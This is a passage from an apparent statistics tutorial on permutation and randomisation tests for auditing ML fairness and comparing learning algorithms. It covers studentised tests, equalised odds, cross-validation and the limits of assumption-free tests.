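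*Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) applies the test to acceptance rates. For each job, it compares one demographic group's rate with the overall rate, using 5,000 shuffles. The overall rate includes the group itself, but this does not affect the p-value. If the group makes up a share s of the applicants, the gap between its rate and the overall rate is 1 − s times the gap between its rate and everyone else's, in the real data and in every shuffle.

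The study then combines the jobs' p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. Each p-value is the share of shuffles with a larger difference, calculated without the added 1, so it can be zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single zero would make the combined p-value zero regardless of the others.

### What the shuffle assumes about the groups

DiCiccio and colleagues worked out when a group permutation test is valid for a fairness audit. Write X for a person's features, Y for the true outcome and P₀ and P₁ for the joint distributions of X and Y in the two groups. The two null hypotheses are:

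- sharp: P₀ = P₁
- weak: θ(P₀) = θ(P₁), where θ is a single metric, such as the model's false negative rate

The names come from the theory of experiments. *Studentized sensitivity analysis for the sample average treatment effect* compares equal distributions to Fisher's sharp null, under which a treatment affects nobody, and equal means to Jerzy Neyman's weak null, under which its average effect is zero.

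The test is exact under the sharp null hypothesis, for the same reason as in Fisher's example of heights. If the groups have identical distributions of features and outcomes, a model that does not use group membership also gives them identical distributions of predictions and outcomes, so every reassignment of people to groups is equally likely. But auditors rarely care about the sharp null hypothesis. Groups often differ in income, age or how frequently they repay loans, and the auditor usually knows this already, so a rejection may only confirm such a difference.

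For some metrics, two groups with equal values must also have identical distributions. The probability of yes fully determines the distribution of a yes-or-no decision, so two groups with equal selection rates have identical distributions of decisions. Shuffling all the group labels therefore gives an exact test of demographic parity. It also gives an exact test of equal accuracy, because each prediction is either right or wrong.

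Testing the sharp null hypothesis requires a statistic that responds to more than averages. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, point out that a difference in means has no power against distributions with the same mean but different shapes. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) avoids this problem. Its null hypothesis is that group labels are exchangeable given the sizes of the model's errors, and its statistic sums the squared distances between two groups' whole error curves. A large value shows that the groups' errors differ somewhere, though not necessarily on average.

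### Why the shuffled spread can be wrong

Suppose a model predicts medical costs and the metric is its average error in dollars. Group 0 has n₀ people whose errors have variance σ₀², and group 1 has n₁ people whose errors have variance σ₁². The average error is the same in both populations, so the weak null hypothesis is true. From one test set to another, the difference between the two sample averages has variance

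σ₀²/n₀ + σ₁²/n₁.

A shuffle draws both groups from a single pool of N = n₀ + n₁ people. The variance in the pool is the weighted average (n₀σ₀² + n₁σ₁²)/N, so the difference between the shuffled averages has a variance of about

(n₀σ₀² + n₁σ₁²)/N × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) = σ₀²/n₁ + σ₁²/n₀.

Each group's variance is now divided by the size of the other group, so the two expressions agree only if the groups have equal sizes or equal variances, which is the condition Chung and Romano give.

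If group 0 has 900 people, group 1 has 100, and the errors in group 1 have twice the standard deviation of those in group 0, the shuffled differences have only 59% of the correct spread. A test at the 5% level then has a false alarm rate of about 25%. If the larger group has the more variable errors, the false alarm rate drops to about 0.1% and the test misses many real differences. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't help, because the ratio of the shuffled spread to the correct spread stays the same.

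For medians, Chung and Romano show that the shuffled spread is generally wrong, even with equal group sizes, unless the two distributions have the same density at the median.

DiCiccio and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in FairTest, an open-source auditing package that shuffles the data to test whether a protected attribute, such as age, is correlated with the model's error. If errors are more variable at some ages than at others, age and error can be dependent even when they are uncorrelated. Shuffling removes this dependence as well as any correlation, so the correlations computed from the shuffled data have the wrong spread for a test of zero correlation.

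### False negative rates

Shuffling all the group labels is less safe for testing false negative rates than for testing selection rates, even though both rates count yes-or-no events. The denominator of a group's false negative rate is its number of positive cases, which changes when the labels are shuffled.

DiCiccio and colleagues use a test set with 200 people in each group. In group 0, 80% have positive outcomes, and in group 1 only 20% do, which gives about 160 positive cases in one and 40 in the other. The model misses 10% of positive cases in both groups, so there is no gap in the population. Each miss has variance 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the estimated gap has variance

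0.09/160 + 0.09/40 = 0.0028,

a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points. Each shuffle divides the 200 positive cases roughly evenly, usually with between 90 and 110 in each group. The variance of the shuffled gap is therefore about

0.09/100 + 0.09/100 = 0.0018,

a standard deviation of 4.2 points.

The ratio of the standard deviations is 0.8. A test at the 5% level should reject when the gap is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, but this one rejects when the gap is more than 1.96 × 0.8 = 1.57 standard deviations from zero. The probability of a gap that large is about 12%, close to the rejection rate DiCiccio and colleagues found when they simulated this case.

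When two groups are the same size, this error always leads to too many false alarms, because dividing the positive cases evenly gives the gap its smallest possible variance. With unequal groups, it can lead to too few. Suppose one group has 900 people and the other 100, with 50 positive cases in each. The shuffles put about 90 positive cases in the larger group and 10 in the smaller, which makes the shuffled gap vary much more than the real one. By the same calculation, the false alarm rate is about 0.1%.

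An auditor usually wants to name the disadvantaged group as well as report a gap, and excess false alarms make naming the wrong group more likely. In the 200-person case, suppose the true false negative rate is very slightly higher in group 0. On nearly 6% of test sets, the auditor would then conclude that group 1 has the higher rate. A valid two-sided test at the 5% level would lead to this error at most 2.5% of the time.

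### Dividing the gap by its standard error

The remedy, as with paired swaps, is a studentised statistic. For false negative rates it is

S = (FNR₀ − FNR₁) / √[FNR₀(1 − FNR₀)/m₀ + FNR₁(1 − FNR₁)/m₁],

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of positive cases in the two groups. After every shuffle, the analyst recomputes the whole fraction, including m₀ and m₁. The real gap may be noisier than the shuffled ones, but each is now in units of its own standard error. In large samples both the real statistic and the shuffled ones follow a standard normal distribution when the weak null hypothesis is true.

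Using the studentised statistic instead of the plain gap can change the test's conclusion. Suppose the model misses 16 of the 160 positive cases in group 0 and 8 of the 40 in group 1, a gap of 10 percentage points. Shuffling group membership among all 400 people and using the plain gap as the test statistic gives a p-value of about 0.03. The standard error of the observed gap is 6.8 points, so the studentised statistic is 1.48 in absolute value, and its p-value is about 0.14.

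Chung and Romano proved that the method works for a wide range of metrics. If the two distributions are identical, the test remains exact, because shuffling group labels gives an exact test for any statistic, including the studentised gap. If the distributions differ but the metric is equal in both groups, the false alarm rate approaches the chosen level as both groups grow. The metric has to behave like an average in large samples, and the analyst needs a standard error that converges to the right value. *Randomization Inference* (2024) restates the theorem and reports a simulation that varies the share of men in the sample, in which the studentised difference in means has approximately correct rejection rates.

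Chung and Romano's proof uses the fact that a shuffled group behaves almost like a fresh sample from a mixture of the two populations. The match is not exact, because the shuffle draws people without replacement, but they show that this makes no difference in the limit. They also show that, against small differences, the studentised shuffled test has the same limiting power as the classical test that takes its cut-off from the normal distribution. Georg Neuhaus had earlier found that studentising repaired permutation tests for censored data, and Arnold Janssen extended the result to means.

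DiCiccio and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for false negative rates, provided that both groups contain positive cases and the rate is not too close to 0 or 1. This condition matters in small groups. With a 10% false negative rate, a group with 40 positive cases has no false negatives in 1.5% of test sets, and a group with 10 has none in 35%. The formula then gives that group's rate a standard error of zero, and if neither group has any false negatives, the statistic is zero divided by zero. The analyst should choose a rule for handling such cases before seeing the data, and has to apply it in the same way to the real data and the shuffles.

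### Metrics without a formula for the standard error

Many metrics have no convenient formula for the standard error, so for these DiCiccio and colleagues estimate it with the bootstrap. They resample each group separately with replacement, recompute the gap T* each time, and average (T* − T)², where T is the gap before resampling. The square root of this average is the standard error. The full algorithm repeats this procedure for every shuffle, so 1,000 shuffles with 1,000 bootstrap samples each require about a million calculations of the metric.

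In their experiments, they used the bootstrap only for the real gap and divided all the shuffled gaps by the standard deviation of the shuffled gaps. This shortcut reduces the million calculations to about 2,000, and they report that the two methods give approximately equal estimates. They do not discuss that the shortcut loses exactness under the sharp null hypothesis. Exactness requires the analyst to treat the real data and the shuffles in the same way, but here the divisors come from different procedures, so only the large-sample guarantee remains.

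Anyone who programs the test from the paper should also correct the last step of its Algorithm 1. The printed formula counts the shuffles with a statistic smaller than the real one and never divides by the number of shuffles. If 20 of 1,000 shuffles are at least as extreme as the real data, and the rest are smaller, the formula returns 980. Later in the paper, DiCiccio and colleagues correctly describe the p-value in words as the share of shuffles at least as extreme as the real result. With the added 1 that Phipson and Smyth recommend, the two-sided p-value is

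p = (1 + number of shuffles with |Sᵢ| ≥ |S|) / (1 + m),

where S is the real studentised gap, Sᵢ is the gap after shuffle i, and m is now the number of shuffles. In the example, p is 21/1,001, or 0.021.

### Shuffling within each outcome

Another way to repair the test for false negative rates is to shuffle group labels separately among the positive cases and among the negative cases. In the 200-person example, every shuffle then leaves 160 positive cases in group 0 and 40 in group 1, so the shuffled gap has the right variance.

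DiCiccio and colleagues describe this test as exact if the features of positive cases have the same distribution in both groups, and likewise for negative cases. Positive outcomes need not be equally common in the two groups. An even weaker condition is enough for a gap in false negative rates. The model either misses a positive case or does not, so if cases are independent and the probability of a miss is the same in both groups, the misses are exchangeable regardless of the features' distributions. The test is therefore exact under the weak null hypothesis itself. A similar argument applies to precision if the analyst shuffles group labels among the cases that the model predicted to be positive.

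When one group has 16 misses in 160 positive cases and the other has 8 in 40, this shuffle gives a p-value of 0.10. The studentised test gives 0.14, and both are well above the 0.03 from shuffling everyone.

The calculation needs no random shuffles, because the number of misses in one group follows a hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing cards without replacement. This is Fisher's exact test. In the earlier 100-case example, model B misses 8 of the 40 positive cases in group 1 and 6 of the 10 in group 2, or 14 of 50 overall. If the analyst picks 10 of the 50 at random, the probability of getting at least 6 misses is 0.020. The observed gap is 40 points, and no division of the misses gives a gap that large in the opposite direction, so 0.020 is also the two-sided p-value.

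For a single error rate, shuffling within the outcome is better because it is exact in small samples and needs no standard error. Studentising is more useful for metrics that depend on more than one yes-or-no probability.

### Comparing how well a model ranks each group

One such metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which measures how well a model's scores rank people. Within a group, it is the probability that a random positive case has a higher score than a random negative case. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The analyst estimates the AUC by pairing every positive case with every negative case and finding the share of pairs in which the positive case scores higher.

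Two groups can have the same AUC but very different scores. Suppose a model gives group 0's negative cases a score of 0.1 and its positive cases 0.3, while group 1's negative cases score 0.5 and its positive cases 0.7. Both groups have an AUC of 1. After a shuffle, each group contains people from both original groups, and a positive case with a score of 0.3 ranks below a negative case with 0.5. If the original groups are the same size and have equally many positive cases, the AUC in a shuffled group averages about 0.75. The shuffles therefore show how the gap would vary in a population where the model ranks cases much less accurately than it does in either real group. Shuffling within each outcome does not solve this, because it still mixes the two sets of scores.

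DiCiccio and colleagues proved that studentising does solve it in large samples. In a group with m positive and k negative cases, the variance of the estimated AUC is approximately

(Q₁ − AUC²)/m + (Q₂ − AUC²)/k,

where Q₁ is the probability that one random positive case outranks two random negative cases, and Q₂ is the probability that two random positive cases both outrank one random negative case. The formula in the main text of their paper attaches Q₁ to the negative cases and Q₂ to the positive ones, but the derivation in the appendix has them the right way round. Standard software estimates the variance with DeLong's method, so few analysts would need to program either version.

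### Equalised odds when outcomes are continuous

Equalised odds requires a model's predictions to be independent of group membership among people with the same true outcome (Ŷ ⊥ A | Y). When both predictions and outcomes are yes or no, shuffling group membership within each outcome tests this condition exactly, and the analyst can use the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates as the statistic. But if the outcome is a number, such as a year's medical spending, few people share the same value, so shuffling within each value leaves most group labels unchanged.

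Romano, Bates and Candès (2020), in *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes*, replace the shuffle with a random draw. For each person, they draw an artificial group label from the distribution of A given that person's outcome Y, without looking at the prediction. If 30% of people with a certain level of spending belong to group 1, each person at that level gets the label 1 with probability 0.3. These labels, which they call fair dummies, satisfy equalised odds by construction. The test then has four steps:

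1. Split the test set in two. On one half, fit an auxiliary model that predicts Ŷ from the real group label and the outcome.
2. On the other half, measure the auxiliary model's average squared error, t.
3. Replace the real labels in that half with fair dummies and measure the error again. Repeat this K times.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of repetitions with an error no larger than t) / (K + 1).

If the model violates equalised odds, the real labels help predict Ŷ and the dummies do not, so t is unusually small. The preprint reverses the inequality in step 4, which would give the clearest violations the largest p-values. The published version gives the correct inequality.

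The p-value is valid whatever auxiliary model the analyst chooses, provided that the test cases are independent draws from one population and the dummies come from the true distribution of A given Y. That distribution is usually unknown. Romano and colleagues estimate how outcomes are distributed within each group, using a smooth curve fitted to the training data, and convert the result with Bayes' rule:

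Pr(A = 1 | Y = y) = f₁(y)π₁ / [f₁(y)π₁ + f₀(y)π₀],

where f₀ and f₁ are the estimated densities of the outcome in the two groups and π₀ and π₁ are the groups' shares of the population. Their theorem does not cover errors in this estimate. If the curve is poor, for instance among the few people with very high medical costs, the dummies can differ systematically from the real labels even when the model satisfies equalised odds.

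Drawing the group labels without regard to the outcome would remove the need for an estimate. However, Romano and colleagues note that this would test demographic parity instead, which even a perfect predictor can violate.

One illustration of the test uses simulated data in which 90% of people belong to one group. An ordinary linear model had a typical error of 1.79 in the larger group and 5.48 in the smaller, with a p-value of 0.001. A linear model trained with a penalty for departing from equalised odds had errors of 3.41 and 3.31, with a p-value of 0.476. Predictions improved for the smaller group but got worse for the larger one, and because the larger group is nine times the size, the overall error rose from 2.40 to 3.40.

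On real data, including a survey of 15,656 people's use of medical services and crime figures for 1,994 US communities, ordinary models had small p-values. Models trained to satisfy equalised odds had p-values spread between 0 and 1 over 20 random splits of the data. Fair models would produce this spread, but unfair models would too if the test had little power. Romano and colleagues also used the whole data set to tune the training methods, partly based on results from this same test, and acknowledged that this made the results somewhat optimistic.

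They warn that the test may not detect every violation. Its statistic relies on an auxiliary model that predicts the average Ŷ for a given group and outcome. If a model's predictions have the same average in both groups but vary much more in one, the group label does not help to predict Ŷ, and the test has almost no power. Detecting such a model would require a statistic that also responds to the spread of the predictions.

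### Comparing two verdicts

If an auditor tests two models separately and finds a significant gap in only one, these results do not show that the other model is fairer.

Suppose model A has a gap of 0.10 and model B has a gap of 0.08, each with a standard error of 0.045. Model A's gap is 2.2 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of 0.026. Model B's is 1.8 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of 0.075. At the 5% level, A fails the audit and B passes. Yet the difference between the gaps is only 0.02. If the models' errors were independent, its standard error would be

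√(0.045² + 0.045²) = 0.064,

and its p-value would be 0.75. There is almost no evidence that the models differ.

When both models are tested on the same people, their estimated gaps are usually correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the standard error of the difference is 0.045 × √(2(1 − ρ)). A correlation of 0.8 lowers the standard error to 0.028 and the p-value to 0.48. A difference of 0.02 would be significant at the 5% level only if the correlation exceeded 0.97. The separate p-values contain no information about this correlation, so comparing them cannot replace a paired test.

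The mistake is easier to overlook when the gaps are far apart. In the 100-case example, model A has no gap and a p-value of 1, while model B has a gap of 40 points and a p-value of 0.020. The paired randomisation test gave a p-value of 0.086 for the difference between the gaps, but few readers would hesitate to call A fairer from the separate p-values.

Gelman and Stern (2006) gave the best-known description of the error in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*. They pointed out that even a large change in significance can correspond to a difference well within the range of chance. This goes beyond the objection that any threshold is arbitrary, so that a p-value of 0.049 counts and 0.051 does not.

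Researchers in other fields often make this mistake. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* examined studies that could have tested whether a treatment affected males and females differently. Only 29% of the analyses tested the difference directly. In the rest, researchers most often pointed out that the effect was significant in one sex but not the other. *Venn Diagrams May Indicate Erroneous Statistical Reasoning in Transcriptomics* describes the same habit in studies of gene activity and calls the correct quantity to test a "difference of differences". A comparison of two models' fairness gaps has this form because each gap is already a difference between groups.

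When each model gets a separate verdict, a small test set also makes it easier to pass. Model B's gap of 0.08 has a standard error of 0.045 and passes at the 5% level. With twice as many people in each group, the standard error would be 0.032, and the same gap would fail with a p-value of 0.012. Confidence intervals show this uncertainty. The 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.19 for model A and from −0.01 to 0.17 for model B, so model B's data are compatible with no gap, but also with a gap considerably larger than the one that made model A fail.

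## From fitted models to learning algorithms

All the tests so far compare or audit fitted models. They can't show that one learning algorithm tends to produce better models than another if we have only one model from each, however large the test set.

Suppose two learning algorithms are equally accurate on average, but the accuracy of each fitted model varies with its training set, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If these variations are unrelated, the difference between two fitted models' true accuracies has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. On 10,000 test cases, with the models disagreeing on 10% of them, the standard error of the measured difference is only 0.3 points. The paired randomisation test will then give a significant result in about two-thirds of experiments. Nearly all of these results correctly indicate a difference between the fitted models, but none of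 them reflects a difference in the algorithms' average accuracy. With 100 test cases, only about 7% of experiments give a significant result, because noise in the test set hides most of the real differences between models.

### Four questions and the tests that answer them

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, separate four questions that researchers often treat as interchangeable. For example, a researcher might claim that logistic regression performs well on a problem based on a test of a single fitted model.

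The definitions start from a loss ℓ, which for a classifier can be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The model risk of a fitted model f is its average loss on new cases, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]. The algorithm risk Rₙ is the average of R(f̂ₙ) over random training sets of n cases and random seeds, where f̂ₙ is the model the algorithm produces from each training set and seed. Unlike model risk, it therefore doesn't depend on which training set the analyst happened to have.

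| | Evaluate one | Compare two |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | What is R(f̂ₙ)? | Which of two fitted models has the lower model risk? |
| Learning algorithm | What is Rₙ? | Which of two algorithms has the lower algorithm risk? |

Dietterich had earlier divided the subject more finely, into nine questions. Eight come from combining three choices: classifiers or algorithms, estimating accuracy or choosing between two candidates, and a large or small sample. The ninth asks which algorithm will do better in new application domains. McNemar's test on a separate test set directly compares the accuracy of two classifiers. It is less suited to choosing between algorithms because it uses only one training set, which is smaller than the full sample.

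Even so, Dietterich recommended McNemar's test for algorithms that an analyst can run only once. His advice was for small samples, where noise in the test set usually outweighs variation between training sets, as in the example with 100 test cases. It is much less safe for a modern benchmark with tens of thousands of cases.

### A limit on tests that make no assumptions

Luo and Barber proved that computing alone is not enough to answer the question about algorithms, even for an analyst who can retrain them. Their result covers black-box tests, such as cross-validation, which can run an algorithm any finite number of times on subsets of the data or on simulated data, but can't use knowledge of how the algorithm works. Luo and Barber also require a test's false alarm rate to be at most α for every possible algorithm and every distribution of the data.

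Suppose the analyst has N cases in total and wants to show that an algorithm trained on n cases has a risk below some threshold τ. If R_max is the risk of the worst possible model, and the loss is bounded, then for large N

power ≤ α × [1 + (τ − Rₙ)/(R_max − τ)]^(N/n).

Suppose a problem has two equally common classes that a perfect classifier could separate, and the question is whether an algorithm beats guessing. Then τ = 0.5 and R_max = 1. If the algorithm never makes an error and N is barely larger than n, the power at the 5% level is at most about 10%. Power of 80% requires N to be at least 4 times n for this perfect algorithm, 6 times n for one with 80% accuracy and 15 times n for one with 60% accuracy.

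The bound comes from comparing the perfect algorithm with a sabotaged copy. The copy behaves like the original unless the training set contains a certain rare kind of case, and then it returns a model that is always wrong. Suppose half of all training sets of size n contain such a case. The copy is then wrong half the time on average, no better than guessing, so a valid test can approve it at most 5% of the time. But half of all samples of n cases contain no rare case, and on those samples the analyst can't tell the copy from the original. A test that approved the original more than 10% of the time would therefore approve the copy more than 5% of the time. Testing the algorithm on simulated cases doesn't help, because there are infinitely many possible triggers. More real data helps, since a sample of 4n cases has only a 1 in 16 chance of containing no rare case.

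A simple test comes close to the bound. It splits the data into batches of n + 1 cases, trains on n of them, tests on the one left over and counts the errors. Resampling cannot do much better while remaining valid for every algorithm. If the loss is unbounded, no black-box test has power above α.

The bound for comparing two algorithms is approximately α(1 + Δ/Δ_max)^(N/n), where Δ is the better algorithm's average advantage and Δ_max is the largest advantage any model could have over another. If one algorithm is 5 points more accurate and Δ_max is 1, a test with ten times as many cases as the training size has a power of at most 8%. Reaching 80% power requires 57 times the training size.

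Real algorithms are not sabotaged, so it seems reasonable to assume some regularity, such as stability, which means that dropping one training case barely changes the predictions. Let β be the average change in loss on a new case when one training case is dropped. Luo and Barber show that, for an algorithm without internal randomness, model risk differs from algorithm risk by at most 2nβ on average. If β shrinks faster than 1/n, the two risks converge, and testing a single fitted model is enough.

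But if the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the analyst can assume only that β is at most 2/n, the original bound on power again applies in full. With 1,000 training cases, this assumption allows dropping one case to change whether up to 0.2% of predictions are correct. A thousand effects this small can add up. The sabotaged copy shows how, because any one training case is very unlikely to trigger the sabotage. The same limit applies to comparisons, whether the analyst assumes that each algorithm is stable or that the difference between them is.

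Luo and Barber proved these results for average loss and for comparisons that score two models one test case at a time, but not for fairness gaps. A similar limit probably applies to fairness gaps, because the sabotage argument doesn't seem to depend on the measure. A rare training case could trigger an unfair model as easily as an inaccurate one.

An analyst with limited data can still compare algorithms, but has to ask a narrower question or rely on an assumption they can't fully check with that data. Three common designs do this in different ways.

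### Independent seeds on one data set

In the simplest design, the analyst fixes the training and test sets, then trains each algorithm several times with independent random seeds. Each run gives one score, such as accuracy, a fairness gap or its absolute size. If the two algorithms have the same distribution of scores on these data, all the runs are exchangeable. The analyst can therefore shuffle the scores between the algorithms and compare the observed difference in averages with the differences after shuffling. This test is exact whichever score is used.

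With few runs, the number of arrangements limits how small the p-value can be. Three runs per algorithm allow 20 arrangements, so even if every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Five runs each allow 252 arrangements and a p-value as low as 0.008.

Such small numbers are common in deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) surveyed papers from a leading machine-learning conference in 2022. Of the 18 that used a popular set of simulated physics tasks, 11 reported three to five runs and only three reported more than ten. Scores in this field also tend to cluster around several values, which makes tests based on the normal distribution doubtful for so few runs.

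Adding runs until the result becomes significant raises the false alarm rate. It is about 14% for an analyst who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result. AdaStop is a permutation test that corrects for this repeated testing and for comparisons among several algorithms. In one example, five runs each were enough to distinguish two algorithms, SAC and PPO, on one task, but 30 runs each were not enough on another. Mathieu and colleagues describe the two as performing equally on the second task, but a test that finds no difference does not show that there is none.

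Their guarantee for small samples covers the sharp null hypothesis that the score distributions are identical. For equal means, they prove only that the false alarm rate is right in large samples. Two algorithms can have the same mean score even if one varies much more between runs. In that case, the shuffled difference has the right variance if both algorithms have the same number of runs, as it did for equal-sized groups of people. But three or five runs are too few to rely on a large-sample result.

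The analyst also needs to know what the seed controls. If run 1 of both algorithms uses the same order of training examples, their scores may be correlated, and the analyst should swap scores only within each such pair. This allows far fewer arrangements:

| Runs per algorithm | Smallest two-sided p-value, separate runs | Smallest two-sided p-value, paired runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2/20 = 0.10 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
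| 4 | 2/70 = 0.029 | 2/16 = 0.125 |
| 5 | 2/252 = 0.008 | 2/32 = 0.0625 |
| 6 | 2/924 = 0.002 | 2/64 = 0.031 |

The test's result applies only to the data set used, however many seeds the analyst runs. In the example at the start of this section, suppose each algorithm's average score varies across training sets with a standard deviation of 1 point, and seeds add run-to-run variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With 50 seeds per algorithm, the analyst would find a significant difference on about 89% of training sets, even though the algorithms are equally good across training sets. The test set is fixed too. If it contains only 30 people from the smaller group with positive outcomes, a thousand runs will measure the algorithms' gaps very precisely for those 30 people but reveal little about anyone else. Several runs are still necessary, because retraining experiments have shown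 that fairness scores can vary considerably between seeds.

### Cross-validation folds

Cross-validation varies the training set. With ten folds, the analyst gets ten differences between the algorithms' scores and can flip their signs at random, just as the paired test flips the signs of differences on single cases. *Using permutations instead of student's t distribution for p-values* (Menke and Martinez, 2004) recommended a permutation test over the t-test for such paired differences because it calculates the exact p-value instead of an estimate. Ten differences have only 1,024 possible patterns of signs, so the calculation takes almost no time.

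The calculation is exact only under a very narrow null hypothesis, that both algorithms have the same distribution of outputs for any given training set. If each run also uses fresh random numbers, then each fold's two scores are exchangeable given the data, even when folds share cases, so flipping signs is valid. For algorithms without internal randomness, this hypothesis implies that both get the same score on every fold, so a single fold with unequal scores disproves it without any test.

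Researchers usually want to test whether the algorithms perform equally well on average, and the overlap between folds matters for that hypothesis. Dietterich gives an example with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each case to the class of the most similar training cases. Suppose the data contain a small cluster from one class, and the analyst splits the data into two halves. If the whole cluster falls in one half, the classifier does badly on both folds. On one fold it has to classify the cluster without having seen it in training, and on the other it may mistake the cluster's members for neighbours of cases from the other class. If the cluster is evenly divided, the classifier does well on both folds. The two scores are therefore positively correlated, which random sign flips do not take into account.

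Let J be the number of folds, d̄ the average difference, s² the sample variance of the differences and ρ the correlation between any two of them. The ordinary t-test estimates the variance of d̄ as s²/J. The true variance is, on average, s² × (1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)). No one can estimate ρ reliably from a single cross-validation, so Nadeau and Bengio in effect set it to the share of the data held out for testing. With n₁ training cases and n₂ test cases, ρ/(1 − ρ) is then n₂/n₁, and the corrected statistic is

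t = d̄ / √[(1/J + n₂/n₁) × s²].

For ten folds, n₂/n₁ is 1/9, and the correction makes the standard error 45% larger. If the guess about ρ is right, the ordinary t-test at the 5% level has a false alarm rate of about 15%, and flipping signs gives a similar rate. With 100 random splits, each holding out a tenth of the data, the t-test's false alarm rate rises to about 57%, because the ordinary standard error keeps shrinking as splits are added, even without new data. The corrected standard error can't fall below s√(n₂/n₁).

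Using the corrected statistic in a sign-flipping test does not change the p-value, because the correction multiplies the standard error by the same constant for the real data and for every pattern of signs. The correction works only when the analyst compares t with a t distribution, and its accuracy depends on the guess about ρ. Williams points to this approach, calling it the correlated t-test, and to a Bayesian version.

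Dietterich proposed the 5×2 cv test as an alternative. The analyst splits the data in half, trains on each half and tests on the other, and does this five times with new splits. The two training sets within each split don't overlap. The test divides the first of the ten differences by √[(s₁² + … + s₅²)/5], where sᵢ² is the variance of the two differences in split i, and compares the result with a t distribution with five degrees of freedom. It uses one difference instead of the average because Dietterich had found that correlated folds sometimes gave very poor averages. The derivation relies on independence assumptions that Dietterich acknowledges are false, so the evidence for the test comes from simulations. The test also compares algorithms trained on half the data, which may rank differently when trained on all of it.

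Cross-validation can fail even on the easier problem of evaluating only the models fitted in the folds, without generalising to new training sets. In *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025) studied the Lasso, a form of linear regression with a penalty that sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Confidence intervals for the error of a single Lasso were accurate. Intervals for the difference in error between two Lassos with slightly different penalties contained the true difference much less often than they should have, even in simulations with up to 100,000 cases.

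This happens because the two Lassos' predictions become more similar as the data grow, so the difference between their losses on a test case shrinks towards zero. The effect of replacing one training case also shrinks, but too slowly relative to that difference for the usual formula to hold. But in the same simulations, comparisons between two versions of ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero, met the stability condition that the formula needs.

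Bayle and colleagues offer a conservative alternative that combines a 97.5% interval for each algorithm, [L₁, U₁] and [L₂, U₂], into a 95% interval for the difference, [L₁ − U₂, U₁ − L₂]. The combined interval is valid in large samples whenever the separate intervals are, but it can be very wide because it ignores the correlation between the two algorithms' results.

Fairness gaps are also hard to estimate within a single fold. If 1,000 cases include 30 people from the smaller group with positive outcomes, each of ten folds has three on average. In about 36% of random partitions, at least one fold has none, so its true positive rate for that group is undefined. Assigning people to folds separately within each combination of group and outcome prevents this. But a rate based on three people can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so it makes more sense to pool the predictions from all the folds before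 computing the gap. Each full cross-validation then produces one gap per algorithm, so there are no per-fold differences whose signs can be flipped.

### Several independent data sets

The most direct way to learn how results vary between training sets is to use training sets that share no cases. Williams calls this statistically ideal but hard to achieve with limited real data. If each data set also has its own test cases, the differences between the algorithms' scores are independent across data sets. A test that randomly flips the signs of these differences is then exact under the sharp null hypothesis that the algorithms' scores are exchangeable within each data set.

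As with paired runs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625 with five data sets and 0.031 with six. An analyst therefore needs at least six data sets for a significant result at the 5% level, and with exactly six, the same algorithm has to do better on all of them.

Dividing one large sample into independent parts also changes the question. An analyst who splits 12,000 cases into six parts, with 1,500 for training and 500 for testing in each, learns which algorithm is better when trained on 1,500 cases. An algorithm that needs more data to do well may lose this comparison but still be the better choice for the full sample. Luo and Barber describe the same trade-off. Their bound permits high power only when the training size is small relative to the data available. The sign-flipping test doesn't contradict that bound, because it isn't valid for every pair of algorithms with equal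 average performance. As with scores on single cases, the differences can average zero and still be skewed, and six data sets may easily miss the rare large differences.

A compromise is to use separate training sets but one common test set, as the DELVE project did in the 1990s. This leaves more cases for training, but the differences are no longer fully independent, because every model is tested on the same cases. Flipping signs then supports a conclusion about new training sets, but only for that test set. DELVE instead used an analysis of variance, which separately estimates the variation from the training sets and from the test cases. For a fairness gap, the common test set is often the weaker part of the design, since it may contain few people from the smaller group.

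The data sets can also come from different tasks, such as lending, hiring and medical diagnosis. Comparing algorithms across tasks is Dietterich's ninth question. Each task now counts as one observation, so adding a thousand applicants to the lending data does not add another. With more than two algorithms, analysts often use the Friedman test, which ranks the algorithms within each task and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Using ranks avoids comparing a 2-point gap in one task with a 2-point gap in another, but it discards the size of every difference.

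A conclusion about new tasks also requires the tasks studied to resemble a random sample of those the algorithms will face, but researchers usually choose data sets because they are public and familiar. If the algorithms' scores are exchangeable within each task, the sign-flipping test remains valid for the chosen tasks, but its p-value can't show whether the better algorithm would also do better on other tasks.

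## Testing whether an algorithm is both fairer and no less accurate

A company that replaces one model with another usually wants the new one to be fairer without being less accurate. The common shortcut of reporting a significant improvement in fairness and no significant difference in accuracy does not establish this, because a test on a small sample can miss a large loss in accuracy. Suppose two models disagree on 20 of 200 test cases, with the old model right on 13 of these and the new one on 7. The new model's accuracy is 3 percentage points lower, but the paired randomisation test gives a p-value of 0.26.

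To support the claim that a new model is fairer and no less accurate, the analyst has to reverse the burden of proof on accuracy and take as the null hypothesis that the new model is less accurate. The analyst must also combine this test with the fairness test, and how to do so depends on whether success means improving on any metric or on all of them.

### Claiming that something improved

An audit may test many metrics and report only those that improved. If ten independent metrics have no true differences, testing each at the 5% level produces at least one false alarm in about 40% of audits (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing the level α by the number of tests, k.

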